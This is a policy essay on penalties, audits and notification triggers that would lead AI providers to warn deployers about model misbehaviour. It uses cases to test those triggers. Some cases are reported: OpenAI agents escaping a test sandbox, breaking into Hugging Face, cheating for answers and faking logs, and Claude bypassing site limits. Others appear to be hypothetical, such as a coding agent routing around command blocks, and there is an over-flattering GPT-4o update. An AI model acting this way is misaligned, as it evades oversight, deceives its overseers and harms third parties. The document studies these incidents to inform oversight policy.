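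The table applies the condition to penalty caps in existing laws, assuming a provider with worldwide turnover of $10 billion. None of these laws clearly requires notice to deployers about a misbehaving model, so the figures show only what penalties of this size could achieve.

| Penalty cap | Maximum for this provider | Lowest chance of discovery at which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (per violation) | $1 million | 91% |
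| New York, RAISE Act (repeat violation) | $3 million | 77% |
| GDPR, processor's duty to notify | $200 million | 5% |
| Cyber Resilience Act | $250 million | 4% |

A fixed cap of $1 million is small for a company of this size, while a percentage of turnover grows with the company. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the provider expected to pay a tenth of the GDPR cap, or $20 million, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 33% for disclosure to make financial sense.

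How a law counts violations could matter as much as the cap on penalties. If each uninformed deployer counted as a separate violation, a cap of $1 million per violation would allow a total penalty of $3 billion for 3,000 deployers. Disclosure would then pay even if the chance of discovery were only 0.3%.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a provider always pays the penalty if its silence is discovered. In practice, an authority may have to prove that the provider knew about the incident. If the authority has a 50% chance of proving this, the $90 million penalty in the example must double to $180 million to have the same effect.

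The condition also leaves out the harm that a notice prevents. Suppose an early warning would let deployers avoid damage for which the provider would otherwise expect to pay $4 million. Disclosure then costs the provider a net $6 million, and the necessary penalty falls from $90 million to $50 million.

Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. If customers can take precautions, such a firm has a reason to disclose even bad news, because it pays less when they avoid harm. To give customers a reason to take those precautions, the law must let the firm refuse compensation to those who were careless. This incentive to disclose is probably weak for AI providers, since their contracts often limit what a deployer can claim.

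A provider may hope to repair the fault quietly and avoid having to decide whether to disclose it. If the repair takes longer than expected, more deployers suffer damage and disclosure becomes more expensive, so a provider that has waited a month may be less willing to disclose than it was on the first day.

Finally, the people who decide whether to disclose can have interests that differ from the company's. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied managers who traded in their company's shares before it disclosed a cyberattack. Managers were less likely to do this where state law clearly required disclosure than where they had more discretion. This suggests that a vague threshold gives managers time and an excuse to put their own interests first.

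### The incentive not to look

If a provider has to write to 3,000 customers about every fault it finds, it may look less hard for faults and so have fewer to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell analyse this problem in a model where each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. They compare a rule that requires firms to disclose what they learn with one that lets them stay silent.

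Invented figures that fit their model show the difference. Suppose an untested agent is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly risky. Its provider earns $16 million if customers know it is safe, $4 million if they know it is risky, and $9 million if they know nobody has tested it.

- If disclosure is mandatory, a provider that tests its agent earns $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million. A provider that doesn't test earns $9 million, so the test is worth $1 million.
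- If disclosure is voluntary, a provider can hide a bad result. Customers partly suspect this, so any silent provider earns about $7 million. A provider that tests earns $16 million or $7 million, an average of $11.5 million, so the test is worth $4.5 million.

A provider whose test costs $1.5 million would therefore run it only if disclosure were voluntary. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to the provider because it can hide bad results, and because customers trust an untested product less than they would if disclosure were mandatory.

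Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers all the information that firms have, but firms have less of it. Firms run more tests when disclosure is voluntary, and customers hear about the good results.

That benefit does little for incident notification, because deployers need the bad results to protect themselves. However, the model omits one point in favour of voluntary disclosure. A provider that finds a fault can often repair it, and deployers would then benefit from the test even if they never heard about it.

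An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. It found that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Only buyers might need to be allowed to stay silent. The figures above for Polinsky and Shavell's model with a straight-line demand curve show how overspending can happen. The information is worth $2 million to society, but a provider that could hide bad results would pay up to $4.5 million for it.

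*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's result. When sellers know more than buyers before investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome. AI providers are often in that position, since their engineers usually have some idea of what a test will find before they run it.

Governments can require testing as well as disclosure, but they can't perfectly control what firms investigate. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government with such control should also make firms disclose the results, but their examples show the gaps in actual testing rules. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. An AI rule might similarly require a provider to test whether its agent complies with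 a block on a command, but not whether the agent gets the same result through another program.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. None of the 19 countries imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

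Record-keeping rules may be easier to write, because the regulator doesn't need to predict the fault. If a provider must keep customer complaints and the agent's activity logs, an investigator can later work out what the provider knew or could have known. That would make it easier to enforce a rule like HIPAA's, which covers what a company ought to have known.

Such rules would still not make a provider search for faults that nobody has complained about. A notification duty could discourage work like Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting a lower penalty for faults that a provider finds itself and discloses promptly.

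### Audits and their limits

In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) modelled how a government could use audits to enforce a reporting duty. In their model, two firms with connected computer systems each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report breaches. An authority that receives a report can help the other firm protect itself. It also audits firms at random and penalises them for unreported breaches.

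In this model, a firm reports a breach only if the chance of an audit is at least *D*/(*D* + *F*). This is the same condition as above, except that a breach can come out only through an audit. Without audits, no penalty is large enough to make a firm report. If disclosure costs a firm as much as the penalty, the authority must audit half of all firms. In Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, that would mean more than 40,000 audits.

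The government could instead audit less often and raise the penalty, but auditors can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss a fifth of their breaches. At the lowest audit rate that makes firms report, a firm that missed its breach has the same expected loss as one that reported. Very frequent audits also make firms spend more on security than is worthwhile.

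Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting duty is most useful when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at warning other firms. They doubt that authorities warn other firms well enough to justify the duty. A provider that notified deployers directly would not depend on an authority to pass on the warning.

Auditing AI providers would require far fewer visits than auditing German firms, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. But each audit would be harder. Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach, whereas an auditor could easily miss a behaviour that appears once in millions of sessions.

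The second model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) suggests that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That seems to contradict Polinsky and Shavell, who expect a disclosure duty to make firms investigate less. The results differ because in Polinsky and Shavell's model a firm breaks no rule by failing to disclose what it doesn't know, whereas in Laube and Böhme's first model the authority penalises unreported breaches even if the firm didn't know about them, which gives the firm a reason to look. So a penalty that applies only to known incidents could discourage monitoring, while one that also covers incidents a provider should have found could encourage it but might also punish some honest mistakes.

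### Evidence of concealment

Companies seem to hide serious incidents. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined 276 cyberattacks on 156 American public companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies had to disclose attacks that materially damaged their business. They disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them or at the same time. Outsiders discovered another 47 after the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it.

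| | Attacks the company disclosed | Attacks the company withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in share value within three days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall in share value within a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The larger share-price falls suggest that companies withheld the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, but the withheld attacks were also worse by two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records.

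Amir and colleagues then used Dye's theory to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. In the theory, managers disclose an attack if the loss is no greater than the discount investors already apply to a silent company's shares. Amir and colleagues assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and this limit, which makes the limit 1.44%, twice the average disclosed loss. Dividing this by the average loss from withheld attacks, 3.56%, gives about 40%. By this estimate, managers disclosed when investors saw roughly a 40% chance that the company was hiding an attack.

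This figure is a rough estimate, because the study could include only withheld attacks that later became public. If the attacks that stayed secret were less serious, for example, the true figure would be higher. The figure also concerns what companies told investors, and some may have warned their customers privately.

Companies that concealed cyber-attacks usually justified their silence by calling the attack immaterial, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own summary. The researchers suspect the real reason was fear of lawsuits, which almost always follow disclosure. Lawsuits also follow when an outsider reveals an attack, so a company that hides one may face little extra legal cost. In the condition above, *D* is high and *F* is close to zero.

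The companies that disclosed attacks were more likely to be in high-tech industries, where the risk of litigation is greater. They also had stronger governance and more financial analysts following them, which made attacks more likely to be discovered. Lawsuits over an incident itself may therefore discourage disclosure, while lawsuits over failing to disclose it may encourage disclosure.

AI incidents have come to light in similar ways. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and AI developers themselves. A company that an agent has broken into has good reason to complain. The coding agent's detours are probably much less likely to be discovered, because they stay inside each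 customer's own systems, where the customer may never notice them.

### What could make disclosure more likely

A lawmaker who can't raise penalties enough could try to raise *q*, the chance of discovery, or lower *D*, the cost of disclosure. Safe harbours lower *D* by protecting a firm from some legal consequences of what it discloses. GovAI recommends piloting them to encourage early and candid reports to authorities.

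A safe harbour for notices to deployers would need narrower terms, because deployers are the most likely to have been harmed. Suppose $6 million of the provider's $10 million disclosure cost consists of legal claims and fines. If the law removed these only for providers that disclose, the penalty needed to deter concealment at a 10% chance of discovery would fall from $90 million to $30 million. But if most of the $6 million is compensation for deployers, the safe harbour would make them bear the loss and give the provider less reason to prevent the next incident.

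A better version would protect providers that give notice but keep them liable for the harm. A court could refuse to treat a promptly sent warning as an admission of fault, and a regulator could waive its fine for the incident, while the payments firm kept its right to compensation for corrupted transactions. This would lower *D* by less, but it wouldn't excuse a careless release.

India favours non-punitive incident reporting, which likewise removes the fear that a report will lead to a fine. That may help an authority learn about incidents, but a provider that discloses one could still lose customers or face private lawsuits. If a non-punitive scheme also has no penalty for silence, *F* is zero, and a provider that cares only about money will report an incident only if disclosure is free or discovery is certain.

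*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. This gives developers a reason to join, but deployers would not receive the information.

The paper also suggests removing developers' names from damaging reports, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose researcher co-wrote it. Anonymity would protect a developer's reputation, but it can't work for notification, because a deployer must know which model to restrict. The paper also suggests that developers pay a sum upfront and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The threat of losing the money would increase *F* without a court case, although somebody would still have to discover the concealment.

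Whistleblower protection raises *q*. Suppose 20 engineers know about the coding agent's detours, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting a cover-up. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%, and the penalty needed to make disclosure worthwhile falls to about $5.6 million. If only three engineers know, the chance is 14%. A provider that wants to keep the fault secret might therefore tell fewer people, which would also make it harder to repair. The effect of whistleblower protection also depends on which disclosures it covers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns with authorities or inside the company, but it would not clearly protect an engineer who wrote to the payments firm.

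Outside audits also raise *q*, and unlike whistleblower protection, they don't depend on an employee taking a personal risk. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve independent auditors to help detect misreporting. For notification, an auditor could compare a provider's internal incident records with the notices it sent to deployers. This would be cheaper than testing the model from scratch, but it would catch only what the provider had written down. Such audits would be more useful if governments specified which data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends. An auditor could also sample customer complaints and check whether anyone had investigated them, which would make it harder for a provider to benefit from not looking for incidents.

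## Which events should trigger notice

A penalty for failing to notify works only if providers know which events they must disclose. A law can define those events by the harm they caused, by what the model did, by what the provider has learned about the model, or by a cause that several small events share. A list of events is probably the best basis for warning deployers, because a provider can apply it before it knows the cause or the damage. But a list omits faults that nobody foresaw, so deployers also need another trigger to cover those.

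### Four kinds of trigger

A harm trigger requires notice once a model has caused damage. For the coding agent, it would apply when a detour corrupted a customer's data. This rule produces few notices, so recipients have good reason to take them seriously. But one deployer must be harmed before the others receive notice, and the provider may never learn of the damage, because the corrupted data is on the customer's servers.

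A listed-event trigger requires notice when the model does something on a list, whatever the outcome. If the list included getting past an access restriction, it would cover the agent's detour at the payments firm even if the detour changed nothing important. The provider would not need to know why the agent did it. However, someone has to write the list in advance, and an incident may not fit it. In 2026, OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident where AI agents overran a German wiki. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

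A property trigger requires notice when the provider discovers that the model has a certain tendency, such as deceiving users or working around restrictions. A test result is enough, so the provider can warn deployers before anything has gone wrong for a customer. But almost every model misbehaves occasionally, and a provider can argue that three cases in a million sessions are not a tendency. The trigger also misses any tendency the provider has never tested for.

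OpenAI has published research on its models' properties for years but had no standard for disclosing events. After the news about the wiki, it wrote that it was time to set one for "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Deployers can read the reports, but the framework is voluntary and no law obliges OpenAI to send them.

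A pattern trigger requires notice when several events, each too small to matter alone, turn out to have the same cause. The provider's forty complaints about the coding agent are an example. This trigger is useful for faults that do a little damage in many places, which no single deployer would recognise. It misses a serious event that happens only once, and it works only if someone collects and compares the small events.

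The same fault can set off several triggers at different times. Suppose the agent first gets past a block in March, the fortieth complaint arrives in May, tests confirm the tendency in June, and the agent corrupts a ledger in July. A listed-event trigger would give deployers four months more warning than a harm trigger if the provider saw the agent get past the block in March. If it didn't, the complaints in May would be its first reason to send a notice.

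### A test on ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten incidents. The criteria combine most of the triggers above, although an international response is a much bigger step than an email to deployers.

Assessors first check whether AI contributed to the incident and whether an existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. They then look for three conditions that justify escalation without confirmed harm: a model has helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its weights have left the developer's control, or the developer has lost control of the model itself. Next, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and assess any they find together with the new one. Finally,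 they consider the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is irreversible, and near misses that reveal a fault in other systems. The result is "escalate", "alert" (which calls for support or information sharing) or "discard".

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with the help of Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian effort to plant propaganda in AI training data |
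| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear. Users produced the deepfakes at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as a minor incident, but grouping them led to escalation. The exposed database met the near-miss criterion because it had caused little harm but could have caused a lot.

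The coding agent in the table researched and publicly targeted a maintainer who had rejected its proposed change to a piece of software. Of the ten cases, this is the closest to an alignment-relevant incident at a deployer. Any trigger would have failed here because nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so no provider could have known that it had customers to warn.

The study is small, and its results depend heavily on judgement. Under the scale's quantified descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm was severe enough in any single category of harm to require escalation. Both scored one level below that threshold in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding these scores together, so the decision to escalate them seems to have gone beyond the written criteria. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have reached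 different results.

They blame four design patterns in current rules for missed incidents:

- **Confirmed harm.** Most triggers require harm even when the danger is visible earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next.
- **Incidents assessed one at a time.** This misses harm that accumulates. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine IT incidents with the same root cause.
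- **Tests that developers can't apply.** A developer's logs do not show whether a model has infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights.
- **Events with a beginning and an end.** Some harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

These four criticisms come from reading the laws alongside the ten cases. Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to the incidents, not the AI Act or SB 53, so they did not measure how many incidents those laws would miss. The criticism about confirmed harm follows from the wording of the laws, so it does not depend on such a measurement.

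For continuous harm, they propose that developers monitor its normal rate and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. This could make a property trigger more workable. A provider would have to tell deployers if an update made its model encourage users' delusions much more often, but not that the model sometimes does so, which deployers could assume of any model. The developers would first need shared definitions, or each would in effect choose its own idea of normal.

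### Events that always require notice

The study uses public health as its model for escalating incidents that have caused no harm. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza in humans. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI incident this way if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

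The coding agent clearly meets the last condition, since the provider sees the behaviour and the deployer sees the damage. At the payments firm, there may also be little time to intervene. But the firm can reverse many wrong transactions, and the agent can do little irreversible harm in the web studio's folder of drafts. By these standards, the agent's detours would probably not make an international list. A list for deployers can be longer, because a notice takes far less effort than an international response.

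Disease lists also work because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, whereas no test can show that a model has "deceived" someone, and a provider could always say that the model was mistaken. A list for AI should therefore describe conduct that a record can show, such as "the model wrote a false entry in its activity log". Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, partly because assessors can rarely determine it early on.

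They identify only one trigger in current rules that does not require confirmed harm, SB 53's clause on a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. New York has adopted the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice arguably has another such trigger, because it counts a model's copying of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The deception clause is still much less automatic than the smallpox rule. A developer must report deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, whereas a country must report a single smallpox case without showing that an epidemic is likely.

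### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes who learned what and when.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and told the public the next day. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had also informed the maker of a flawed software product and was notifying the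 owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. According to GovAI, OpenAI also notified EU authorities.

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law's deception clause could be relevant, because the research organisation METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The clause excludes tests that set out to provoke deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, not honesty towards OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. A report would still have required a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

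OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This is a listed-event trigger, and the word "could" would bring in near misses. The proposal would still require reports to the state rather than notices to customers.

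OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. That would reassure a customer after a data breach or an outage, but a business that runs OpenAI's agents also needs to know whether those agents might behave the same way.

They might have, to some extent. An internal research model, which had no deployers, did most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release, also took part and copied private data into a public dataset. Some of the causes OpenAI identified could also arise outside hacking tests. The agents cheated to improve their scores, persisted with tasks they could not solve, and accepted goals from one another. Of the tasks they discussed during the break-in, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had previously solved. The payments firm could easily give its agent an impossible task by accident.

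The strongest reason to think deployers were safe is that OpenAI had left its usual protections out of the test. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a deployer that writes its own instructions and software may not get the same protection, so the finding was probably the most useful one for deployers in OpenAI's account. OpenAI published it five weeks after first disclosing its role.

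### Claude's actions on real websites

The incidents that Anthropic described in October 2026 were much less serious but closer to what customers do. During tests and internal use, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

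Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and published its report, which customers could read along with everyone else. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company also stopped giving its models live web access in internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

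This news directly concerned deployers, because Anthropic's staff are in much the same position as its customers when they use Claude for their own work. If the hospital group let Claude fill in forms on insurers' websites, it faced the same decision about web access that Anthropic had just made for its tests. It might have kept the access but had an employee approve each form. Whether that was worth the trouble would depend on how often Claude had misbehaved, and in what circumstances.

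### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off" before the update's release. The company went ahead because formal tests and a small user trial looked good, and no pre-release test measured this kind of behaviour.

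OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It gave the public some details that week and a fuller explanation on 2 May. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

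The update changed ChatGPT, so the news mattered most to businesses whose staff used it. If employees at a clinic had used it that weekend to draft replies to anxious patients, restoring the old model would not have corrected the replies they had already sent. With a notice giving the dates, the clinic would have known which replies to reread.

An announcement of the update itself would have helped even earlier, because an employee who noticed strange answers on Saturday would have known that the model had changed. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. Such announcements make incidents easier for deployers to spot, although they are not incident notices.

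### How the triggers would have worked

The table shows how the four triggers apply to these cases. Its entry for the listed event is based on an assumed rule about models that get past an access restriction.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Claude on real websites | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Yes, but to outsiders rather than deployers | Probably not, as the impact was minimal | No confirmed harm before the withdrawal |
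| Listed event | Yes, by 20 July at the latest | Yes for the workarounds, but not for the form | No |
| Property | Arguably from late May, if OpenAI had followed up the early signs | Yes, a readiness to work around restrictions | Yes, by Sunday 27 April |
| Pattern | Yes, if OpenAI had connected the events of May to July | Yes, if the cases shared a cause | Yes, once complaints pointed to the update |

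A harm trigger would have helped deployers very little in any of these cases. The property and pattern triggers cover the most cases, but most of the table's "ifs" apply to them. Both depend on the provider's own analysis, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had the early evidence but did not recognise what it meant. A provider would find it harder to dispute that a model had got past a restriction.

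No sensible list of reportable incidents would have included the GPT-4o fault, because no single flattering reply is an incident. A trigger based on the model's properties could cover it without a debate about how dangerous flattery is. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage flattery, so the company could be required to notify customers whenever it finds that a model no longer follows those rules in some important respect. The same approach would have required Boeing to correct its 737 MAX manual. However, a provider could reduce its obligations by promising less in its published rules.

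These cases all became public because someone thought they mattered, so testing a trigger against them can show which important events it would miss, but not how many trivial events it would require notice for.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI recommends that authorities require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum would leave lower-risk incidents and early warning signs to voluntary information sharing. Both address reports to authorities, and some of their arguments change when the reports go to deployers.

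GovAI and the Forum agree that near misses can be informative. GovAI notes that even limited, voluntary investigations of this year's incidents produced concrete lessons, and the Forum accepts that minor incidents may be relevant to safety. Gomez and colleagues note that aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame. No binding AI rule requires companies to report them.

Sources disagree about whether companies will share this information voluntarily. GovAI wants mandatory reports because current rules have not reliably revealed incidents. The Forum calls the first year of its sharing agreement promising and says it has led to concrete improvements, but its brief does not describe any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used. How well the agreement works matters less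 to deployers than it seems, because it does not include them.

The Forum wants definitions that companies can apply consistently, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, so that trivial reports do not bury important ones. The demand for precision is reasonable, but it does not justify waiting for harm, because "the model got past an access restriction" is at least as precise as "serious harm to a person's health". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's own advisers, warned against relying only on past harm and recommended that policymakers also use prediction, simulation and adversarial testing. SB 53, which became law a few months later, still relies mostly on harm.

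The Forum is also concerned that companies will share less if sharing creates a duty to report. This is a good argument against a rule that applies when a company tells the Forum about a near miss, but a weaker one against a rule that applies when the company discovers it, because the company would then have to report the near miss whether or not it told the Forum. A rule based on discovery could still discourage companies from looking for near misses.

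The Forum is probably right that rushed reports can be unreliable if providers have to explain the cause. This is a problem for a pattern trigger, which depends on a shared cause. It matters much less for a listed event, since the provider can report what the model did and say that it doesn't yet know why.

The Forum warns that an authority may receive reports without being able to respond to them. This concern applies less to deployers, which can withdraw an agent's permissions themselves.

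On balance, GovAI has the better argument about near misses in models that deployers are already using. Providers hold most of the early evidence and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report it. The Forum's objections are better reasons to keep the list of triggering events short and precise than to let providers decide what to report.

### Incidents in testing and internal use

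GovAI's other proposal is harder to apply to deployers, because no other business deploys a model that only its developer uses. The provider would have customers to notify only if the incident also revealed something about a model they run or will soon receive.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a model works around restrictions during internal use, the provider could include a warning with the release instead of sending a separate notice.

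A provider may also discover an incident long after customers have started using the model. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system during a test in January, and it notified the affected parties. By then, customers had presumably been using the finished version for months, and they had reason to ask whether it had the same tendency.

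Models from one company share much of their training, so almost any failed test could be relevant to a released model. Providers also run tests designed to make models misbehave, often with safeguards switched off. If every such result required a notice, deployers would receive many reports about conditions that don't exist in their own systems.

A blanket exemption for testing, however, would exclude serious incidents. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. Yet the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so the break-in would probably not have been reportable. The draft predates the news of the break-in, which may explain the mismatch.

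SB 53 has a narrower exemption, which covers only tests designed to provoke the deception in question. Extending this approach to other conduct would separate what a model was told to do in a test from what it did without being told to. OpenAI told the agents in its test to attack practice targets, so deployers did not need notice of each successful attack. But OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A provider could owe deployers notice of such uninstructed behaviour unless it had good evidence that the versions they were using would not do the same.

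## How serious, how certain and for which deployers

A provider with a list of triggering events knows what conduct to look for, but must still decide whether to notify a particular business about a particular case. Laws often rely on a word such as "material" to set that threshold, as the American bank rule and California's SB 53 both do.

"Material" can refer to how bad the harm could be, how sure the provider is that the fault exists, or whether this deployer is exposed to it. Suppose the coding agent's provider decides the detours are not material. It may think a detour rarely does much damage, its engineers may suspect a flaw in their test, or it may know that most customers never give the agent access to anything important. These reasons call for different responses. More testing would settle the engineers' doubts, but if only some customers are exposed, the provider should still notify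 those customers.

### Open standards and very high numbers

The GDPR sets an open standard for reporting breaches to regulators. The breach must be "likely to result in a risk" to people, which Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls a relatively low bar. An open standard can cover a breach that nobody foresaw. But this one combines severity and certainty in a single test, and a company that would rather not report can usually interpret it so that it doesn't have to. For example, it is unclear whether a 5% chance of a corrupted ledger is "likely to result in a risk".

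Legislators can also change an open standard substantially by adding one adjective. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, separately from the Digital Omnibus on AI, that companies report only breaches likely to result in a "high risk". Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* suggests that notification fatigue may have prompted the change, and EU data protection authorities backed it in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The lower threshold was still in force in October 2026, when the member states had agreed their negotiating position but the European Parliament had not, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is based on too few states to show which threshold works better.

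SB 53 instead sets very high thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These leave little to dispute, but Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The harm from the coding agent could too. If each of its 3,000 deployers lost $200,000, the total would be $600 million, and a court might treat the losses as 3,000 separate incidents anyway. The thresholds also define only how severe the harm must be. How much more likely a catastrophe must become before a developer has to report deception still depends on the meaning of "materially".

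### DORA's graduated numbers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms, takes a middle course by combining several moderate thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets those thresholds. A firm must report an incident to its regulator if the incident affected a critical service and met at least two of the criteria below. Meeting any one condition in a row satisfies that criterion.

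| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with; more than 10% of daily transactions by number or value; or any client or financial firm that is especially important to the business or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
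| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or regulatory compliance |
| Cost | More than €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

A successful malicious break-in that may lead to data loss is reportable without a second criterion.

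Gomez and colleagues recommend DORA's approach as measurable and graduated, but their summary leaves out the condition about critical services. That condition matters because it tests exposure. Three hours' downtime can count if it stops a bank's payments, but not if it stops the staff canteen's booking system.

If the payments firm were in the EU, it would almost certainly have to report the incident if the agent corrupted a day's transactions, but probably not if the agent got past a block without changing anything. The exception for break-ins would not apply, because it requires malice.

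Graduated numerical thresholds don't guarantee that the reported incidents are serious. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or roughly one for every six firms, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. Firms reported no costs or costs below €1,000 for about half of the incidents, although some may have wrongly left out staff time, and they left the cost field blank for a further 15%.

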